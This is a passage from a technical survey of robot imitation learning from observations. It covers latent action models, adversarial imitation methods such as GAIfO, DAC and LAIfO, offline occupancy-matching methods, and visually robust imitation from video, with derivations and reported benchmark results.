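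Pretraining on true actions therefore does not always give the best results. Ye and colleagues suspect that it ties a model too closely to the original robot's action space. *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025) reports that smaller models also performed better when pretrained on latent actions than on true robot actions, both on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and on a real robot.

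*LAPT-Scale* (2026), published in October, is among the newest systems of this kind. It labels human videos with latent actions, pretrains a policy on them, aligns that policy with a particular robot and then trains it on specific tasks. Some competing systems instead estimate people's movements and convert them into approximate robot actions. Latent actions avoid that step but are harder to interpret.

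### When the background moves more than the agent

The encoder has no information about which changes the agent caused. Ye and colleagues found that some of LAPA's codes for human video corresponded to camera movements. They suggest such codes could be useful for navigation, but they are a distraction in controlling an arm bolted to a table.

Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, analysed a simplified model in which both networks are linear and the next observation is

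o′ = o + q + ε,

where q is the change the agent caused and ε is every other change. If neither is correlated with the current observation, training amounts to principal component analysis on q + ε, meaning that the code keeps the directions in which the total change varies most. When ε is zero and the code is large enough, it captures the agent's actions completely, without any labels.

Suppose instead that an arm's movement has a variance of 1, traffic outside the window has a variance of 4, and the code can hold only one number. Encoding the arm leaves an error of 4, while encoding the traffic leaves an error of 1. The code that minimises the error therefore describes only the traffic.

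Zhang and colleagues also found that codes capture actions better when the demonstrator behaves more randomly. If the current frame already reveals what the demonstrator will do next, the decoder can predict the result without the code, so the code need not contain the action. This is inconvenient for imitation, since consistent experts are otherwise good demonstrators. Edwards and colleagues had earlier found that ILPO did worse with deterministic demonstrations.

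In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) tested latent action learning on four simulated walking and running tasks with video backgrounds, a shaking camera and changes in the agent's colour. Each task had 5,000 recorded trajectories, of which at most 128 included actions. Under these conditions, LAPO did worse than behaviour cloning on the labelled trajectories alone.

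LAOM, a modified version of LAPO, expands the code from 128 numbers to 8,192 and no longer restricts the codes to a fixed list. It also predicts a compact representation of the next frame instead of its pixels. A linear model, or *probe*, trained to predict the true actions from the codes, measures their quality. LAOM's codes were eight times better than LAPO's by this measure, but its performance at the tasks only doubled, leaving it barely ahead of cloning the labelled data. One likely reason is that a large code can contain both the arm and the traffic. The probe can ignore the traffic, but a latent policy has to predict the whole code, including background changes it can't foresee.

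*What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) compares many designs and reaches a compatible conclusion, that indirect measures of code quality can rule out bad models but cannot reliably rank good ones. LAPO remained a strong baseline in that comparison, and latent actions improved policies on real robots.

### How much the labels help

Nikulin and colleagues obtained a larger improvement by using the labels earlier. The usual procedure is to learn the codes first and use labelled data only to translate them into actions. They used the same labelled trajectories while training the encoder, penalising it when a linear layer could not predict the true action from its codes. With about 2.5% of the data labelled, this raised performance by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 44% of what cloning achieved with every action labelled.

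This is a large gain from few labels, but those labels came from the same recordings, with the same distractions, as the rest of the data. Nobody has robot actions for even 2.5% of YouTube's videos of people. *Segment to Focus* (2026) points out that needing action labels brings back the dependence on labels that latent actions were supposed to remove, and looks for a remedy that doesn't use them.

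Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, explain why the usual training goes wrong and compare several remedies. The decoder has to predict the next frame's background as well as the agent's position, and it can get information about how the background has changed only from the code. They prove for the linear model that, when the background varies in every direction, every code that minimises the prediction error depends on the next background.

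They also found this leakage in LAPA. They gave its encoder a current frame showing one robot and a next frame in which a second robot made the same movement. The decoder received the same current frame and the encoder's code. If the code had contained only the movement, the decoder would have drawn the first robot in its new position, but its output resembled the second robot. The output's similarity to the correct next frame was 7.3 decibels below that of a normal reconstruction. Its similarity to the frame with the second robot was only 1.9 decibels below that of a normal reconstruction of that robot.

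One remedy is to give the encoder representations from DINOv2, a pretrained vision network, instead of pixels. These representations depend more on objects and less on backgrounds, and codes learned from them followed the manipulated objects more often than codes learned from pixels. Another remedy uses two recordings of the same movement, made against different backgrounds or from different cameras. The encoder computes the code from one recording, and the decoder has to use it to predict the next frame of the other, so details specific to one recording are of little use.

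Action labels work for a related reason. Suppose a linear readout of the code predicts some target with an average squared error of L, and the target changes by at most η (also a squared distance) when only the background changes. The readouts for the same movement against two backgrounds then differ by at most

6L + 3η

in average squared distance. The bound follows from splitting the difference into three parts, two prediction errors and the change in the target, and using the fact that the square of a sum of three terms is at most three times the sum of their squares. For true actions, η is zero.

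The bound covers only the part of the code that the readout uses. To constrain the whole code, the target must have at least as many dimensions as the code, so a few motor commands cannot constrain all 8,192 numbers in LAOM's code. Lee and colleagues also suggest optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves, as a target that needs no labels. This should help with changes in colour or lighting, but it is less promising for a shaking camera or passing traffic, which also produce optical flow. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the remedies improved control in distracting environments like those Nikulin and colleagues used, and reduced leakage on real robot video.

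### A policy without a reward

All these methods produce a policy and can cope with some changes to the robot. If a technician swaps the motor wires, BCO can repeat its practice phase and relabel the old recording. A latent policy that outputs "one cell to the right" needs only a new mapping to motor commands, which can be learned from a few labelled moves.

A change to the corridor is harder to handle. If someone blocks the way from cell 2 to cell 3 and opens a side passage from cell 1 to the charger, the policy still outputs "one cell to the right", and the robot drives into the barrier. The robot hasn't learned to value reaching the charger, so it can't learn from further practice that the side passage is worth taking.

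For the same reason, imitation alone gives the learner no way to improve on the expert. LAPO outperformed the expert in 9 of the 16 games, but only after Schmidt and Jiang fine-tuned its policy on the games' own rewards. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) combines demonstrations with a reward supplied by the environment throughout training. The learner infers the expert's actions from its own exploration and follows them only while the expert appears to be outperforming the learner. It earned up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement learner without demonstrations.

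## Training a classifier on state changes and imitating through it

Instead of guessing the expert's actions, a learner can practise until a classifier can no longer tell its state changes from the expert's. Generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO), the adversarial method of Torabi and colleagues, works this way. Its discriminator receives pairs of successive states and outputs D(s,s′), the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. GAIfO repeats four steps:

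1. Run the current policy and store its transitions.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise D on the expert's transitions and lower it on the learner's.
3. Give each of the learner's transitions the reward −log(1 − D(s,s′)).
4. Improve the policy on this reward with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can move in one step.

Some papers label the learner's data 1 and the expert's 0, which swaps D and 1 − D in every formula.

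### What the loop minimises

GAIfO adapts Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which runs the same loop on state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon had shown that IRL with an unrestricted reward leads to an exact match with the expert's occupancy. This is a bad target when the recording is finite, because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair missing from it. They therefore added a penalty on the reward function that allows any positive reward but rises steeply when the expert's own pairs earn close to nothing. With this penalty, IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to finding the policy that the best discriminator distinguishes least well from the expert. Torabi and colleagues proved the corresponding result for transitions.

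The ideal discriminator outputs μᴱ/(μᴱ + μ^π). Putting this into the discriminator's training objective gives

Σ μᴱ log[μᴱ/(μᴱ + μ^π)] + Σ μ^π log[μ^π/(μᴱ + μ^π)] = KL(μᴱ‖m) + KL(μ^π‖m) − 2 log 2,

where the sums run over all transitions and m is the average of the two occupancies. The two KL terms make up the Jensen–Shannon divergence (some definitions halve it). It is zero when the occupancies match and 2 log 2, about 1.39, when they have nothing in common, so it stays finite even if the learner does things the expert never did. With the discriminator held fixed, the policy affects only the average of log(1 − D) over the learner's transitions. Lowering that average is the same as raising the reward in step 3.

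### One update in the corridor

Suppose the learner initially chooses left, right and stay equally often, while the expert drives straight to the charger. The table gives the occupancies for γ = 0.9, with an ideal discriminator before and after one policy update.

| Move | Expert | Learner before | D | Reward | Learner after | New D | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0.10 | 0.158 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.110 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
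| 2 → 3 | 0.09 | 0.100 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.114 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| 3 → 3 | 0.81 | 0.150 | 0.84 | 1.86 | 0.549 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| All others | 0 | 0.592 | 0 | 0 | 0.226 | 0 | 0 |

In cell 2, the long-run value (Q) of going right under the first set of rewards is 6.8, compared with 4.6 for staying and 3.8 for going left. A simple stand-in for the TRPO update multiplies each action's probability by exp(Q/2), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After this update, the learner goes right from cell 2 with probability 65%, and its chance of leaving the charger on any step falls from 33% to 8%.

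The reward for staying on the charger then halves, because the learner's occupancy for that move has risen from 0.150 to 0.549. The reward for 2 → 3 also falls, although this is what the expert does in cell 2. The learner still sometimes wanders off the charger, so it makes this move more often than the expert, which only has to arrive once.

### Results against methods that see actions

Torabi and colleagues tested GAIfO on four simulated tasks, which were balancing a double pendulum, swinging up a pendulum, hopping on one leg (Hopper) and walking on two (Walker2D). The short version of the paper, *Adversarial Imitation Learning from State-only Demonstrations* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019), reports results for 1 to 20 demonstrations, each averaged over ten trials. GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, which also received the expert's actions, and both equalled the expert on the swing-up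 task. BCO did well at balancing but poorly on the other three tasks, and Torabi and colleagues suspect this was because small early errors compounded. GAIfO's learner encounters its own errors while practising and can correct them.

### Three reward formulas

Programmers use three formulas to turn D into a reward.

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
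| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

All three rewards increase with D, and in a corridor where the robot runs forever, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. But many tasks end when a robot falls over or reaches its goal, and most implementations then give no further reward, so the sign of the reward matters. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows that −log(1 − D), which is never negative, encourages the learner to keep the episode going, while log D, which is never positive, encourages it to end the episode early.

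Their example has a start state, a middle state and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal, while the learner returns from the middle to the start once before finishing. Half of the expert's moves are start → middle, and so are half of the learner's, so D = 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the learner's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. Going back earns nothing. With γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, and the detour earns 2.44. The learner therefore does better by repeating the first step than by copying the expert, unless γ is below about 0.73.

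The opposite problem arises with log D in a task where the expert stays upright. If D is 0.5 at every step, a robot that walks forever receives a total reward of −69, while one that falls immediately receives −0.69. The third formula can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily tells the learner's clumsy moves from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and the learner may again learn to end the episode early.

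A favourable reward bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper policy without demonstrations, using the reward −log(1 − D) with the discriminator's output D fixed at 0.5 for every input. The robot therefore received 0.69 per step whatever it did. The policy still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, because staying upright is a large part of the task.

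Their repair, Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), adds an *absorbing state* that the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. The expert's and learner's data both include this state, marked by an extra input, and the discriminator learns a reward for being in it. This restores the theory's assumption that visits are counted over an endless run. In the three-state example, the expert reaches the absorbing state sooner than the learner, so a larger share of its visits are there. If we recompute the ideal discriminator with this state included, the direct route earns 70.0 and the detour 69.0, even with −log(1 − D).

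Kostrikov and colleagues also tested the repair on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, as quickly as possible. With 600 human demonstrations and no absorbing state, the reward −log(1 − D) failed completely. DAC learned both tasks from the same kind of data.

### Reusing old experience

GAIL needs few demonstrations but up to 25 million steps of practice on standard walking tasks, partly because it discards its transitions after every policy update. DAC keeps them in a *replay buffer* and trains both the discriminator and the policy on them, which cut the amount of practice by a factor of about ten on average. Its discriminator therefore compares the expert with a mixture of all the learner's past policies rather than only the current one. Correcting for this would require weighting each sample by how likely the current policy is to produce it.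 Kostrikov and colleagues left the weights out because they are hard to estimate, and found that the method worked without them.

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations*, give a more principled version for state-only demonstrations, called OPOLO. Writing μᴿ for the occupancy of the buffer, they use the bound

KL(μ^π(s,s′)‖μᴱ(s,s′)) ≤ average of log[μᴿ(s,s′)/μᴱ(s,s′)] + KL(μ^π(s,a)‖μᴿ(s,a)),

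where the average is over the learner's transitions. The first term says how much the expert's transitions differ from the buffer's, and a discriminator can estimate it from stored data. The second penalises a policy for straying from the actions in the buffer. The two sides differ by the inverse dynamics disagreement between the learner and the buffer, so the bound is exact when each transition identifies its action and tends to loosen as the environment gets noisier. A further change of variables lets OPOLO train on stored transitions and starting states alone, without fresh samples for each update. It also fits an inverse dynamics model, as BCO does, but uses the inferred actions only to nudge the policy.

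The table shows average scores with four demonstrations. DACfO is a version of DAC whose discriminator sees transitions instead of state-action pairs.

| Method | Sees expert's actions | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCO | No | 3,881 | 1,846 | 421 | 257 | 1,530 |
| DACfO | No | 7,036 | 3,523 | 3,033 | 185 | 4,921 |
| OPOLO | No | 7,337 | 3,517 | 3,803 | 257 | 5,784 |
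| DAC | Yes | 6,900 | 3,534 | 4,131 | 232 | 5,424 |
| Expert | – | 7,562 | 3,590 | 3,753 | 260 | 5,545 |

Without the actions, DAC scored about 9% lower on Ant and 27% lower on Walker, and OPOLO made up most or all of the difference. This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which plain transition matching failed on Ant while imitation with actions did well. The set-ups differ, but the most likely explanation is that missing actions mainly slow down training, so a method that discards its data may reach the end of training before it has learned the task. Removing OPOLO's inverse model also slowed learning slightly but made little difference to the final scores.

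### Learning from a fixed dataset

Practice on a real robot can be expensive or dangerous. In the *offline* version of the problem, the learner instead works from the expert's states and a fixed set of recordings of other agents. These recordings include actions, but their quality is unknown, so the learner has to find the useful actions in them.

Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, do this with three separate training stages. Their method, SMODICE, first trains a discriminator once on single states, to estimate

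R(s) = log[μᴱ(s)/μᴼ(s)],

where μᴼ is the occupancy of the offline data. It then fits a value function V to this reward, with a penalty for leaving the data. Finally it clones the recorded actions, giving each one a weight that grows with R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). An action from a poor demonstrator can thus get a high weight if it leads towards states that the expert visits. In a navigation task, the weights were highest at the beginning of the correct path, where a wrong turn does the most damage.

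Ma and colleagues gave SMODICE a single expert trajectory for each of six tasks. For the four locomotion tasks, the offline data combined up to 200 expert trajectories with about a million random transitions. SMODICE came close to expert performance on all four and did about as well as DemoDICE, a similar method that uses the expert's actions. Ma and colleagues' version of ORIL used the same kind of classifier but trained its policy with ordinary offline reinforcement learning, and it failed on some tasks. At least part of the instability in these methods therefore comes from the policy training, so improving the classifier alone would not remove it.

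Matching single states cannot tell a clockwise expert from an anticlockwise one. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *LobsDICE*, match transitions instead. Their learner minimises the transition divergence plus α times a penalty for leaving the data, where α sets how cautious it is. The whole problem reduces to a single convex minimisation over a function ν of the state, without alternating between a policy and a critic. Each recorded action then gets a cloning weight proportional to

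exp([r(s,s′) + γν(s′) − ν(s)]/(1 + α)),

where r is the log-ratio of expert to offline transitions. The practical version is exact only for deterministic dynamics, because it uses one recorded outcome in place of an average over possible outcomes. LobsDICE outperformed the offline baselines in its authors' tests.

Both methods use a ratio of densities, which doesn't measure how far apart two states are. In *Offline Imitation from Observation via Primal Wasserstein State Occupancy Matching*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2023) replace this ratio with a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. They learn the distance between states from the data. Their framework includes SMODICE as a special case, and they report better results than several earlier methods.

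The good results may depend heavily on how researchers build the offline data. Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Value from Observations* that mixing expert and random behaviour turns imitation into a filtering problem, since the learner only has to find the good trajectories. To get more realistic data, they ran policies of many skill levels and built a separate dataset from each. On their D4RL locomotion tasks, SMODICE and another offline method, DILO, rarely improved on the policy that produced the data.

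Their own method, VfO, is simpler. One version gives every expert transition a reward of 1 and every other transition a reward of 0. The other uses a discriminator. Both learn a value function from the two datasets together, without needing actions, and then clone the recorded actions that lead to higher values. On Ant and HalfCheetah, both versions came close to a method that trained on the true rewards. On the old kind of mixture, however, the order reversed. SMODICE and DILO did well, and VfO did worse than cloning the data without any expert recordings, so the choice of method depends on the kind of data available. Bloesch and colleagues also let the 0–1 version collect its own data for 20 rounds, starting from a poor policy. It kept improving on three of the four locomotion tasks but levelled off on Hopper.

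### When the discriminator fits too closely

The 0–1 reward is also what a discriminator would output if it had memorised the expert's recording. Adversarial training then stalls, because if D is 0.001 for everything the learner does, −log(1 − D) is about 0.001 everywhere and no move is rewarded much more than another. Kostrikov and colleagues note that the discriminator overfits in this way even more easily when it trains on a replay buffer. They add a gradient penalty, which penalises sharp changes in its output between similar inputs.

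Ho and Ermon's results show how erratic adversarial imitation can be when data are scarce, even when the expert's actions are available. On Reacher, GAIL with four demonstrations scored −67 on average with a standard deviation of 89, worse than acting at random (−43) and far worse than behavioural cloning (−11). With 11 demonstrations it scored −6. On Walker, its average score rose from 4,878 (standard deviation 2,848) with four demonstrations to 6,850 (standard deviation 39) with 11. Each of these demonstrations had only about 50 steps. The figures don't show whether the discriminator overfitted or the policy was unlucky, but both problems should shrink with more data.

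Another response is to change the type of classifier. *Diffusion Imitation from Observation* (2024) uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise added to its training data, as its discriminator. The model predicts the noise in a transition twice, once with the label "expert" and once with the label "learner". If the error is smaller with the "expert" label, the transition probably came from the expert. A sigmoid function turns the difference between the two errors into a value of D. For example, errors of 0.2 with "expert" and 0.9 with "learner" would give D = 0.67.

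The method, DIFO, outperformed GAIfO, BCO and five others on tasks that included navigation, manipulation, locomotion and image-based games. Computing its reward takes only one denoising step, and averaging over more steps made little difference in tests on two tasks. The comparison covers the whole method, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from less overfitting.

### Motion priors for robots

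Robot designers also use transition discriminators to control how a robot moves while a separate reward tells it what to do. A reward for walking at one metre per second is compatible with shuffling, hopping and flailing. An *adversarial motion prior* adds a second reward from a discriminator that compares the robot's transitions with recorded motion:

total reward = w₁ × task reward + w₂ × discriminator reward.

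The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much the style matters. Transitions suit this purpose because motion capture of a person or a dog contains poses but no motor torques. Someone still has to map the poses onto the robot's body first.

*Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025) applies the idea to robots that walk and handle objects. It takes an existing diffusion discriminator, which had shown less overfitting than the usual kind, and changes its input from state-action pairs to transitions. The reward for the low-level policy is −log(1 − D). This reward favours long episodes, which is probably an advantage for a robot that has to stay on its feet.

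### Why the final discriminator is not a reward function

A motion prior can leave the goal to the task reward, but in plain GAIfO the discriminator supplies the only reward. The trained discriminator becomes less useful for teaching another robot as the imitation improves. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that in GAIL the discriminator has to output 0.5 in all cases at equilibrium. Every transition the expert makes then gets the same reward, which is 0.69, −0.69 or 0 depending on the formula.

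In the Hopper experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues trained a robot on such a reward using an untrained discriminator. The result also applies to a perfectly trained discriminator, because both output a constant 0.5 and so give the same rewards. A new Hopper would learn to stay upright and get about a third of the expert's score, whereas with log D it would learn to fall over.

Saving an earlier discriminator doesn't reliably solve the problem, because its scores compare the expert with the learner's policy at the time. In the corridor, the log-ratio for moving onto the charger was −0.11 when the learner acted at random and −0.24 after one update. Neither number measures how much the expert values the charger. The first discriminator would still train a new robot correctly in the same corridor, since staying on the charger scores far higher than anything else, but this works only because the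 random learner had tried every move.

Suppose someone now opens a side passage from cell 1 to the charger. The move 1 → 3 appears in neither dataset, so the ideal ratio is 0/0, and the network's output there depends on how it extrapolates.

A replay buffer or a fixed dataset keeps the discriminator from settling at 0.5 because the old behaviour remains available for comparison, but it also makes the reward depend on that behaviour. In SMODICE, doubling a state's share of the offline data lowers its reward by log 2, or 0.69, even though the expert and its goal are the same. The penalty for leaving the data compensates for this during the original training, but not for a new robot that receives only the reward.

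An entropy bonus also leaves a reward in the discriminator. If the learner maximises the discriminator's reward plus λ times its policy's entropy, it stops slightly short of matching the expert, and the remaining differences in D are just large enough to keep the policy from becoming more random. These differences form a reward under which the final policy is soft-optimal, but they shrink towards zero as λ does. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except Reacher, and Torabi and colleagues left the entropy term out of their analysis. The remaining reward can also mix the expert's goal with the dynamics of the training environment, which is why adversarial IRL gives its discriminator a special structure.

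## Classifiers that work on learned representations of video

Most of the experiments above used records of the expert's joint angles, speeds and positions, but video contains only pixels. The same kind of discriminator can compare frames instead of states, but the learner then needs much more practice. In *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Video using a State Observer*, Karnan, Torabi and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial imitation on Hopper took more than three times as many steps with video as with the expert's joint states.

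Learning from video is difficult partly because one frame doesn't show velocity. A photograph of an upright pendulum looks the same whether the pendulum is balancing or swinging through the top. A second frame reveals the velocity, and a third shows how the velocity is changing. Researchers model this as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the learner receives observations x and has to infer the states s from them.

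### Classifying by the wrong details

Images also contain details unrelated to behaviour. If the expert's room is brighter than the learner's, a discriminator can distinguish their videos by brightness alone, and its reward then contains no information about what to do.

This can happen even when the expert and the learner work in the same room. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated robot arm to lift a red block, using 100 human demonstrations and a discriminator whose input was single frames without actions. When they added irrelevant blue and green blocks, standard adversarial imitation failed. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it identified the expert's episodes perfectly. The learner performed much better when its practice episodes started from those same positions.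 Generic limits on the network's complexity can't solve this problem, because a discriminator needs information about the blocks' positions to reward lifting one.

The problem gets worse as the learner improves. Once the learner's lifts resemble the expert's, only irrelevant details distinguish them. Żołna and colleagues simulated the end point of this process by giving every expert frame a reward of 1 and every learner frame a reward of 0. A learner trained on these rewards scored about half as high as their method on the plain task and made no progress with the extra blocks.

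TRAIL uses frames in which nobody has started the task yet, such as the first ten of each episode. A discriminator that can distinguish the expert's early frames from the learner's must be using irrelevant details. Whenever its accuracy on these frames is at or above one half, TRAIL reverses the training objective on them, so that the discriminator unlearns those details. With the extra blocks, TRAIL scored about 180 out of 200, compared with about 30 for the same system without this constraint. The constraint is not enough on its own, because TRAIL scored only about 10 without the random image distortions that both versions used during training.

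### Latent Adversarial Imitation from Observations

Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information*, move the discriminator from pixels to a latent space. Their method, LAIfO, repeats four steps:

1. Stack the three most recent frames, crop them at random and encode them as a vector z. The stack one step later gives z′.
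2. Train a discriminator D(z,z′) to separate the expert's video from the learner's replay buffer, with a gradient penalty.
3. Give each of the learner's transitions the reward D(z,z′).
4. Train a critic Q(z,a) to predict the discounted sum of these rewards, and a policy to choose actions that the critic rates highly.

Only the critic's error trains the encoder. The loss is (Q(z,a) − y)², where

y = D(z,z′) + γ Q(z′,a′),

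a′ is the policy's next action, and the Q on the right is the lower of two slowly updated copies of the critic. Giammarino and colleagues block the gradients from the discriminator and the policy, so that z does not favour either side of the adversarial game. This probably also helps against irrelevant cues, since a discriminator that could shape z would fill it with whatever distinguishes the two sets of video. The critic's loss requires actions, which only the learner's own recordings contain, so the encoder never trains on the expert's video.

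### What matching in latent space guarantees

Let J(π) be the expected discounted return of a policy under the task's true reward, and R_max the largest size that reward can have. When the reward depends only on successive states, Giammarino and colleagues prove that

|J(πᴱ) − J(π)| ≤ [2R_max/(1 − γ)] × TV(μ^π(z,z′), μᴱ(z,z′)).

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It ranges from 0 to 1. If the reward also depends on actions, the bound has an extra term for the inverse dynamics disagreement, which the learner can't measure without the expert's actions.

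The proof first bounds the gap in return between the expert and the learner by the TV distance between their distributions of true transitions (s,s′). It then treats the latent transition (z,z′) as evidence about (s,s′). If a given (z,z′) implies the same probabilities over (s,s′) for the expert and the learner, then converting latent transitions into true ones cannot increase the TV distance. The true transitions therefore match at least as closely as the latent ones.

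This argument depends on two assumptions. The expert and the learner must act in the same environment, with the same dynamics and the same relationship between states and images. The vector z must also contain all the information about the current state that is available from the full history of images and past actions. However, the encoder receives only images, and in practice only three.

Past actions matter because, without them, the same images can mean different things under different policies. Suppose the camera can't see whether a gripper is holding a key, which an expert nearly always holds and a beginner rarely does. The same z would then make it likely that the key is held under the expert's policy but unlikely under the beginner's, so matching the expert's latent transitions would not teach the beginner to hold the key.

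The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns range from 0 to 100 and the bound multiplies the total variation (TV) distance by 200, so it gives no useful guarantee until that distance falls below 0.5. Guaranteeing a return within 10 points of the expert's requires a distance of 0.05. LAIfO reduces the distance indirectly, by minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, whose square root is never smaller than the TV distance. To guarantee a distance of 0.05 this way, the divergence would have to fall to 0.0025, from a maximum of about 1.39. The theorem is a good reason to match latent transitions, but it doesn't predict how well a learner will do.

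### LAIfO's results

Giammarino and colleagues tested LAIfO on 13 simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 100 expert episodes for each task. They mainly compared it with PatchAIL, a discriminator that works directly on pixels and scores the image patch by patch. The table shows average scores on six of the tasks. DACfO, their version of the transition-matching method, receives the true states, and the cloning baseline receives images with the expert's actions.

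| Task | Expert | LAIfO | PatchAIL | DACfO (true states) | Cloning (with actions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Balance | 990 | 878 | 966 | 987 | 648 |
| Hopper Hop | 217 | 206 | 191 | 212 | 46 |
| Walker Run | 640 | 618 | 569 | 636 | 133 |
| Cheetah Run | 900 | 773 | 695 | 710 | 106 |
| Quadruped Walk | 970 | 594 | 263 | 826 | 337 |
| Quadruped Run | 950 | 516 | 471 | 870 | 340 |

LAIfO had a higher average score than PatchAIL on nine of the 13 tasks, though many of the differences were within the variation between runs. Its advantage in speed was clearer, as it reached three-quarters of the expert's score in 15% to 90% of PatchAIL's running time on the 11 tasks where they could be compared. Neither method reached that score on the two quadruped tasks, where DACfO came much closer to the expert, so working from video still lowers scores considerably on harder tasks.

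On Walker Run, LAIfO scored 612 with one expert episode and 621 with 100. Random cropping mattered far more than the amount of expert data. Without cropping, the score on the same task fell to 198.

Giammarino and colleagues also compared VMAIL, an earlier method built on a world model that predicts latent states, with a version of LAIfO that receives the expert's actions. The LAIfO version, which is simpler, had the higher average on all 13 tasks. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning an accurate world model during training.

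### When the expert's video looks different

A follow-up by the same team, Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, drops the assumption that the expert's images look like the learner's. The body and the dynamics stay the same, but the lighting, colours or background may change. Their method, C-LAIfO, keeps the critic's loss and adds a *contrastive* loss. It makes two randomly altered copies of each of N image sequences, for example by changing the brightness. For copies i and j of the same sequence, the loss is

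−log [exp(sim(zᵢ,zⱼ)/η) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(zᵢ,z_k)/η)],

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, k runs over all the other copies, and η controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is small when the two copies have similar codes and the other sequences have different ones. With two sequences and η = 1, an encoder that gives everything the same code has a loss of log 3, or about 1.10. One that gives matching copies a similarity of 1 and all others a similarity of 0 has a loss of 0.55.

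| Method | Change of lighting | Broader visual change |
|---|---|---|
| C-LAIfO | 895 | 509 |
| LAIfO with altered images | 65 | 206 |
| PatchAIL with altered images | 18 | 122 |

The second column of scores is noisy, with a standard deviation of 235 for C-LAIfO. When Giammarino and colleagues stopped the critic's loss from training the encoder, the method failed even on the easiest mismatch. A purely contrastive loss teaches the encoder which images to treat as equivalent, but does not specifically encourage it to keep the information the task needs.

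The choice of alterations also mattered, as C-LAIfO struggled both without alterations and with a very broad set. Both of its encoder losses use only the learner's images, so the alterations have to cover the ways the expert's video will differ. The broad set also included horizontal flips, which train the encoder to treat moving left and moving right as the same. This may explain some of the poor performance with that set.

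*Beyond Domain Randomization* (Ramazzina, Giammarino et al., 2025) avoids this choice by converting the video with a fixed formula. Its method, EB-LAIfO, imitates the output of an event camera, which records only changes in brightness. Each pixel becomes +1 if the logarithm of its brightness has risen by at least a threshold since the last frame, −1 if it has fallen by that much, and 0 otherwise. Doubling the brightness of both frames adds log 2 to both logarithms, so their difference stays the same. The method also shifts one frame by a pixel, because otherwise a motionless object would disappear.

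After 500,000 training steps, EB-LAIfO scored 898 under the broadest visual change, and C-LAIfO scored 203. Part of this gap may exist because C-LAIfO learns more slowly, since it reached 509 after four times as many steps in its own paper's test of the same name. With a changed background, EB-LAIfO scored 858 and C-LAIfO scored 441.

Ramazzina and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is unsuitable when the task depends on appearance. If the goal is to pick up a red block and leave a blue one of equal brightness, the two blocks look almost the same in the converted video.

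### Limiting information about the source

A programmer can limit how much the representation reveals about where a frame came from, instead of specifying which visual changes to ignore. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) does this with a method called DisentanGAIL, which it also applies to experts whose bodies differ from the learner's. The method's discriminator encodes each frame as z, then classifies the codes of the last four frames together. Each frame has a label d that shows whether it comes from the expert's environment or the learner's. The *mutual information* I(z,d) is how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about d. With equal numbers of frames from each environment, it is at most one bit.

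They apply two constraints:

- On the expert's demonstrations and the learner's practice, I(z,d) must stay below 0.99 bits, so that the source alone never settles the classification.
- On extra recordings in which both act at random, it must stay close to zero.

A second network estimates the mutual information during training. The encoder could learn representations that make this estimate too low, so Cetin and Celiktutan train two estimators and use the higher value.

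The first constraint is weak in theory, because a code with 0.99 bits of information about a two-way label can still identify the source 99.9% of the time. The second is more selective. Under random behaviour, the two sets of recordings should show similar progress towards the goal, so any remaining difference between them is probably irrelevant.

### Discarding too little or too much

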